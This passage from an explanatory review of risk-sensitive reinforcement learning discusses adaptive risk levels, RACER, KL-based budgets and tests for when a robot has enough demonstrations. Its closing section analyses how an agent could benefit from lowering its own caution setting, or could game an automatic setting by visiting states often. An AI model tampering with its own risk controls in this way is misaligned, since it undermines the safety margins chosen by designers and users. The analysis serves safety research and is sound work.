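(The paper's text swaps the best levels for north and east.) These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because in every wind the differences between levels are no larger than chance would produce. With 100 runs, a failure rate of 44 per cent has a standard error of about 5 points, so the best and worst of ten equally good levels would typically differ by about 15 points, which is the difference in the east wind.

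The experiments with simulated walking robots are more convincing. Friction and body mass varied by up to 20 per cent between episodes. A four-legged robot did better with α = 0.75 than with α = 0.25, while a one-legged hopping robot did better with α = 0.25.

Their method, Automatic Risk Adaptation, sets α separately in each state according to how unfamiliar the state is. One neural network has fixed random weights, and another learns to predict its output in the states that the agent visits. The prediction error u is small in familiar states and large in new ones. After dividing u by its running average, the method sets

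α = 1 − e^(−u)

The agent is therefore almost risk-neutral in very familiar states. It uses α ≈ 0.63 where the error is average and α ≈ 0.95 where the error is three times the average.

On the four-legged robot, the adaptive agent's final return was at least 14 per cent higher than any fixed-level agent's. On the hopping robot, it was about as good as the best fixed levels. With a two-legged robot on rough ground, it eventually had a quarter as many falls as a risk-neutral agent and a seventh as many as the fixed cautious ones, but two of the fixed levels earned more reward.

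Adapting α automatically means choosing a formula instead of a value. When Schubert and colleagues tried two formulas that reacted less strongly to small errors, the four-legged robot hardly improved after the first 200,000 steps. Caution could also keep the agent from exploring. In a version of that task with constant friction and mass, some runs remained cautious and learned much less than others.

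The method would be dangerous for an agent uncertain about its reward, because it measures familiarity by the agent's own experience. After a thousand trips across the unfamiliar surface, the delivery robot would be almost risk-neutral there, because it would know exactly how the surface looks, but it would still have no evidence about whether its owner minds the damage. A safer measure would compare each state with the demonstrations or preferences people supplied, as AdvPO's uncertainty estimate does.

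### How a fixed α relaxes by itself

An agent with a reward posterior may not need to adapt α, because the posterior narrows as evidence arrives. Suppose the unknown reward for a step on the surface has a normal prior with standard deviation 1, and the agent receives observations of it with errors of standard deviation 1. After n observations, the posterior's standard deviation is 1/√(n + 1). At α = 0.9, CVaR subtracts 1.75 from the mean at first, 0.53 after 10 observations and 0.17 after 100. The soft-min's penalty depends on the variance, so at a fixed τ it shrinks even faster. If it also starts at 1.75, it falls to 0.16 after 10 observations and 0.02 after 100.

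The same thing happens in the yard. Suppose the robot can ask people whether the surface is fragile, and each answer is independently correct 80 per cent of the time. One answer of "not fragile" lowers the tenth reward function's probability from 10 per cent to 2.7 per cent, and a second lowers it to 0.7 per cent. With α fixed at 0.9, the robot takes the detour after one such answer and the shortcut after two.

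*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) applies this idea to a small rally car that learns to drive fast off-road with a known reward. Several networks each predict a distribution of returns, and the car maximises the CVaR of the pooled distribution. Disagreement between the networks lowers this score. If one network predicts a certain return of 10 and another a certain 0, the pooled distribution has a CVaR of 0 at α = 0.5, while the average of their separate CVaRs is 5. This difference disappears as the networks' predictions converge. The car also starts with strict limits on its actions and relaxes them only when the networks predict with high confidence that actions near the limit are safe. With these measures, the car reached speeds more than 10 per cent higher than without them and had less than half as many failures during training.

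With a fixed risk level, the agent becomes less cautious as its posterior narrows, which is appropriate only if the evidence justifies the narrowing. If the agent becomes overconfident, it loses its caution even though it could still be wrong about the reward.

### A budget that grows as the policy changes

A Wasserstein set with a fixed radius doesn't relax as the posterior narrows, and it doesn't expand when the policy moves into territory where the reward model is less accurate. Wang and colleagues' growing budget addresses the second problem. Its rule is

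δ = δ₀ + c · KL(π‖π₀)

Here π₀ is the initial model, δ₀ a base budget and c a coefficient. They justify the rule with an inequality that limits the reward model's average error. If h is the size of the error for a response, then for any s > 0,

E_π[h] ≤ ( KL(π‖π₀) + log E_π₀[exp(sh)] ) / s

The second term depends only on the initial model, so the limit rises in proportion to the KL divergence. Suppose the reward model overrates one kind of response by 10, and the initial model produces it once in 1,000 responses, for an average error of 0.01. A policy that produces only such responses has an average error of 10, and its KL divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9.

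The inequality gives only an upper limit, so a policy can move far from the initial model and still produce good responses, as Xu and colleagues' pessimistic policy did. Under a budget based on KL divergence, that policy would have counted as very risky.

Wang and colleagues compared fixed and growing budgets, each with the single bonus and the smoothed one. They report that the growing budget did better than the fixed one and the smoothed bonus better than the single one, but they show this in curves and give no peak scores for the mixed versions. The two versions in their main comparison differ in both budget and bonus.

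A second problem is that the budgets differed greatly in size. The fixed budget was 40. According to the paper's appendix, the growing budget was 10 times the KL divergence, smoothed over 20 updates. It would pass 40 at a divergence of 4 and reach about 320 at the divergence of 32 where the method peaked. The search over fixed budgets stopped at 40, so a larger fixed budget might have done as well as the growing one. The coefficient of 10 was also the highest value tested, so the best coefficient could be higher.

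### Asking for more evidence

All these methods adjust how the agent responds to uncertainty. The agent can also reduce its uncertainty by asking people for more information, and it can use a risk measure to decide when to ask and when to stop.

Brown and Niekum propose a test of whether the agent has seen enough demonstrations. A person sets a tolerance ε for the loss relative to the best policy. After each demonstration, the agent updates its posterior and computes a high-confidence bound on the VaR of its policy's loss. If the bound is below ε, the agent stops asking for demonstrations. If it reaches a maximum number of demonstrations first, it reports failure.

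In one experiment, the test was run on a small grid with several possible starting points and three demonstrations, given one at a time. After two demonstrations, the VaR bounds were all below 0.0074. The third added no information about the reward, since the first two had already shown which cells to avoid and where to go, but the worst-case bound still needed it.

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum) extends this to choosing which question to ask. The robot asks for demonstrations where its policy could generalise badly, so people's effort goes to the uncertainty that matters for performance.

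These tests are only as reliable as the posterior and risk measure they use. A robot that overestimates the demonstrator's reliability can stop asking too soon, because its bound may be below the true loss. Using VaR can also make it stop too soon, because VaR ignores the size of rare losses. Suppose the delivery robot requires the VaR of its loss at α = 0.95 to be below 5. Before it asks anyone, no route passes. After one answer that the surface isn't fragile, which is 80 per cent reliable, the tenth reward function has a probability of 2.7 per cent. The shortcut then passes with a VaR of 0, although its loss would be 44 if that function were true. If the test used the average loss over the worst 5 per cent instead, the robot would need three such answers. This change should be straightforward, since Brown and Niekum expect their method to work with other risk measures.

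The tolerance ε is still a risk setting, but it has a clearer meaning than λ or τ. Asking also has an advantage over adjusting the risk level, because it can reveal that the surface is safe and let the robot use the shortcut.

### Who should hold the setting

Brown and colleagues describe the risk level as a "user specific risk tolerance", which suggests that the user should choose it. This makes sense for a robot vacuum in the user's own home, where she bears the consequences, but less sense for a self-driving car, because other road users bear much of the risk. A regulator could set a minimum level of caution and let the user choose anything above it.

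The designer also knows things the user doesn't, such as how many samples the posterior contains and how often its intervals have been wrong, so it may help to split the decision between them. The designer could choose an ambiguity radius that allows for errors in the posterior, and the user could choose how much average performance to give up for protection against bad outcomes. If a single α covers both, it is unclear whether the caution is there to allow for errors in the posterior or to meet the user's preference.

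Letting the agent change its own setting is riskier, because an agent that can reconsider its plan may gain from making its future self less cautious, even if its aims haven't changed. In the earlier parcel example, a robot using static CVaR with α = 0.8 planned to take route F, then switched to route G after a message from its owner. The switch lowered its score by the original standard from 6 to 5. If the robot could edit its own setting before leaving, it could lower the α it would use after the message to below about 0.14, keep to route F and score 6. It would have no reason to do this if it committed to a plan at the start, since the policy it already prefers is the best one by its current standard. Under the soft-min, the robot also has no such reason in this example, because the message doesn't change its choice.

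Training can create a more direct incentive. If an agent is rewarded for its average return and can control the risk level, the agent will learn to lower that level. In the yard, switching from the detour to the shortcut raises the average return from 4 to 5.

An agent may also be able to influence a setting that adjusts automatically. Under Schubert and colleagues' rule, an agent could become less cautious in a state by visiting it often. Wang and colleagues' algorithm treats the budget as a constant when computing each policy update, so the updates don't directly reward the policy for shrinking its own budget.
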